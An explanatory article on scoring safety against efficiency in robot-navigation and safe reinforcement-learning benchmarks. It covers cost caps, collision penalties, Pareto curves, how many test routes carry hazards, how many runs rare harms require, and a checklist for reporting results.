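A cap excludes robots that cause too much harm, and the benchmark compares efficiency only among the rest. The idea comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent collects reward $r_t$ while keeping a separate measure of harm, the cost $c_t$, within a limit $d$:

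$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]\le d.$$

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduces Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks built around this rule. Safety Gym counts the steps in which an agent does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or touching a fragile object. Any agent whose count exceeds the limit ranks below every agent that stays within it.

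The table gives their results over 18 environments, relative to PPO, a standard training method that ignores cost.

| Training method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The two Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty for harm during training to keep the agent near the limit. They get the lowest reward, but only they roughly meet the limit, so they rank first under the cap.

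Ray and colleagues prefer a cap to a fixed penalty because nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also argue that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing unsafe behavior further makes no meaningful difference. That is plausible for scuffed skirting boards, but much less so for injuries to children, where reducing the rate from 1 in 100 runs to 1 in 1,000 would matter a great deal.

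Under a simple cap, an agent gains nothing by staying well below the limit. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual practice on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym: first check that the average cost is below 25, then compare rewards. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same limit on a faster set of tasks. On two of them, the method PPOLag earned more reward than SACLag but used most of the permitted cost, while SACLag's costs were only 5.4 and 0.4. The usual rule ranks PPOLag first on both tasks. Under Ray and colleagues' stricter rule, an agent within the limit beats another only if it is at least as good on both reward and the rate of harm during training.

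Totals across tasks can also favour methods that take risks. Tomilin and colleagues compared eight methods on 24 combinations of task and difficulty. In each combination, the win went to the method with the highest reward among those that stayed within the limit. P3O won the most, eight, although it exceeded the limit in 29% of the combinations. PPOLag exceeded it in only 4% but won twice. This count does not penalize a method for being dangerous on a task it would not have won anyway.

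The level of the cap matters as much as the rule. PPO ignores cost, yet it stayed within the limit on two of the eight easiest tasks, so the cap didn't test caution there. A cap can also be too strict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that when a single limit of 20 was applied to six Safety Gymnasium tasks, every method's rewards fell close to zero on two of them.

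A cap on average cost still allows a few runs with very high costs. If nine runs have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 240, the average is 24, which is within the limit. Designers can instead cap the probability of exceeding a given cost, or the average cost of the worst runs.

### A price for each harm

An explicit price subtracts points for each collision:

$$\text{SPL}-c\times\frac{\text{collisions}}{\text{runs}}.$$

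The careful robot ranks higher if $c$ is above about 3.1. Unlike a cap, a per-collision penalty gives credit for every collision avoided, and it can be much higher for hitting a child than for hitting a cushion. But designers have to justify the size of the penalty, and few people would want to say how many completed errands make up for an injured child. If the penalty is too low, a quick robot can offset its collisions by finishing enough errands.

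Designers can at least check how much the exact weights affect the rankings. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three places in its 2024 contest stayed the same when progress, time to collision and comfort had equal weight. This check didn't cover the penalty for collisions themselves.

Xia and colleagues' Interactive Navigation Score combines path efficiency with a measure of how little the robot disturbs its surroundings:

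$$\text{INS}_\alpha=\alpha P_{\text{eff}}+(1-\alpha)E_{\text{eff}}.$$

$P_{\text{eff}}$ is essentially SPL, and $E_{\text{eff}}$ falls as the robot moves more mass and pushes harder. Even if $E_{\text{eff}}$ were 0 in every run with a collision and 1 in every other run, the careful robot would rank higher only if $\alpha$, the weight on $P_{\text{eff}}$, were below 0.24, so an equal weighting would rank the hasty one higher.

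Most collisions would lower $E_{\text{eff}}$ far less, because it measures effort, not damage. If a 40-kilogram robot on a 10-metre trip pushes a 1-kilogram vase half a metre, the part of the score that depends on mass falls by about 0.1%, whether or not the vase breaks. $E_{\text{eff}}$ also doesn't require success, so with equal weights, a robot that rolls forward a few centimetres and gives up scores 0.5.

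A scoring rule can also combine a graded penalty with a limit. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) converts the collision rate into a safety score that changes smoothly around a threshold. Designers still have to choose the threshold and how steeply the score falls.

### Separate axes and tradeoff curves

A benchmark can plot safety against efficiency instead of combining them. It then rules out a robot only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. The remaining robots form the tradeoff curve, or Pareto frontier. Both robots in the example are on it, so a hospital and a warehouse could reasonably choose different ones.

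*SPARK* (2025), a safety benchmark for humanoid robots, includes such curves. *Bench-Push* (2025), which tests robots that push objects, gives separate scores for path efficiency and for interaction with objects, and tells users to report both. A study of simulated trucks, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), combines a curve with a strict cap. It first discards every driving policy that had a collision, then plots driver cost against energy cost for the rest.

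Curves can show where caution barely reduces efficiency. Xia and colleagues trained robots with no penalty for touching objects, a small penalty, or a penalty ten times larger. For one of their two robots, the small penalty reduced disturbance with almost no loss of path efficiency. The large penalty reduced disturbance further, but the robots took much longer paths and sometimes failed to arrive.

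However, a curve doesn't produce a single winner, and extreme robots are hard to eliminate. The fastest robot stays on the curve no matter how often it crashes. A robot that never moves also stays on it if every other robot collides at least once. A laboratory could truthfully advertise either robot as Pareto-optimal.

Testing each robot at several levels of caution makes the comparison more useful, because one result per robot can't separate skill from caution. Psychologists have the same problem with people who answer at different speeds. The hasty robot in the example might have 1% collisions and still be faster than the careful one if its designers lowered its speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPOLag with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

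If a benchmark must name a winner, it can then rank robots by speed at a stated level of risk, such as a 1% collision rate. This still caps risk, but readers can see from the rest of the curve how much the ranking depends on the cap.

### The test must contain hazards

No formula can give credit for avoiding a hazard that isn't there. On an empty route, a precaution can only cost time or distance.

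*NAVSIM* gives an example from driving. On the full set of recorded traffic scenes, a blind policy that kept the car's speed and direction constant scored 79%, compared with 91% for human drivers. The researchers then removed scenes where the blind policy scored above 80% or the human scored below 80%. On the remaining scenes, the blind policy scored 22% and the humans 95%.

The share of hazardous routes can decide the ranking even if the formula stays the same. Suppose the hasty robot hits half of all hazards and the careful one a tenth. If 10% of routes contain a hazard, their collision rates are the 5% and 1% in the example. If a share $h$ of routes contains one, the careful robot has the higher SPL when

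$$\frac{1-0.1h}{1.2}>1-0.5h,$$

which means $h>0.4$. A test with hazards on half its routes would therefore rank the careful robot first on plain SPL, by 0.79 to 0.75. Designers who choose how many hazards to include are in effect choosing a price for collisions, often without realizing it.

Filling a test with hazards makes collision rates much higher than in ordinary use, so designers have to reweight them to estimate real risk. And if every route is dangerous, a robot that is always slow appears to have good judgment, so a good test also needs harmless versions of the same scenes, like OSMA-Bench's matched obstacles.

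### Rare harms need many runs

A robot that has not hit anyone may simply not have had enough chances. If it completes $n$ independent runs without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the first two values below, and the others follow from the formula.

| Runs without a collision | Highest collision rate still plausible |
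|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even one collision means many more runs are needed to show that the collision rate is low. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With one failure, it takes 77 runs. The careful robot in the example, with a true collision rate of 1%, has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a collision.

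Comparing two robots also takes many runs. According to *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 runs per robot. By the same calculation, detecting the difference between collision rates of 1% and 5% takes about 285 runs per robot, and between rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, about 2,900.

Many robotics tests are much smaller. *RoboLab* (2026) runs each policy ten times per task, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It therefore reports totals across tasks and recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about a single task.

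These calculations assume independent runs. Three hundred trips through the same kitchen, if it has no glass doors, provide little evidence about how an agent handles them. Results can also vary between training runs of the same method. Tomilin and colleagues found that the uncertainty in final scores averaged about 40% of the mean with three training runs and 22% with five.

Simulation can supply more runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a few real runs with many simulated ones and still get valid confidence intervals. This works less well for rare harms, because real runs without collisions provide little evidence about how accurately the simulator predicts collisions.

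### What to report

Readers can't interpret collision counts without knowing what counts as a collision. Pham and colleagues count consecutive contacts as one event, so a long scrape doesn't look like dozens of collisions. They also point out that some programs detect contact by checking whether the robot failed to move, which misses a robot that slides along a wall. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) records a collision when a hazard shifts by more than 1 millimetre, then recalculates some results with a 10-millimetre threshold to check whether tiny nudges affect them.

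The unit of a collision rate also affects which robots score well. The rate in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* divides collisions by time steps, which favours slower robots, just as a rate per kilometre favours longer paths. The survey warns that its rate gives all collisions equal weight, however severe.

A benchmark report that lets readers judge both speed and caution would include the following:

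- The number of runs that ended in collision-free success, in success with a collision, in harmless failure and in harmful failure.
- Collisions per run, grouped by severity and by what the robot hit, with the rule for detecting them.
- Path length and completion time as separate figures, with the reference path, its clearance and the time limit.
- Requests for help and refusals, and how many of them were appropriate.
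- Any tolerance band, cap or price in the score, and whether the ranking changes when that number is halved or doubled.
- The share of test routes that contain a hazard, with separate results for routes that don't.
- Results at two or more levels of caution, if the robot has an adjustable setting.
- The number of runs, buildings and training runs, with confidence intervals, including an upper bound for any harm that never occurred.
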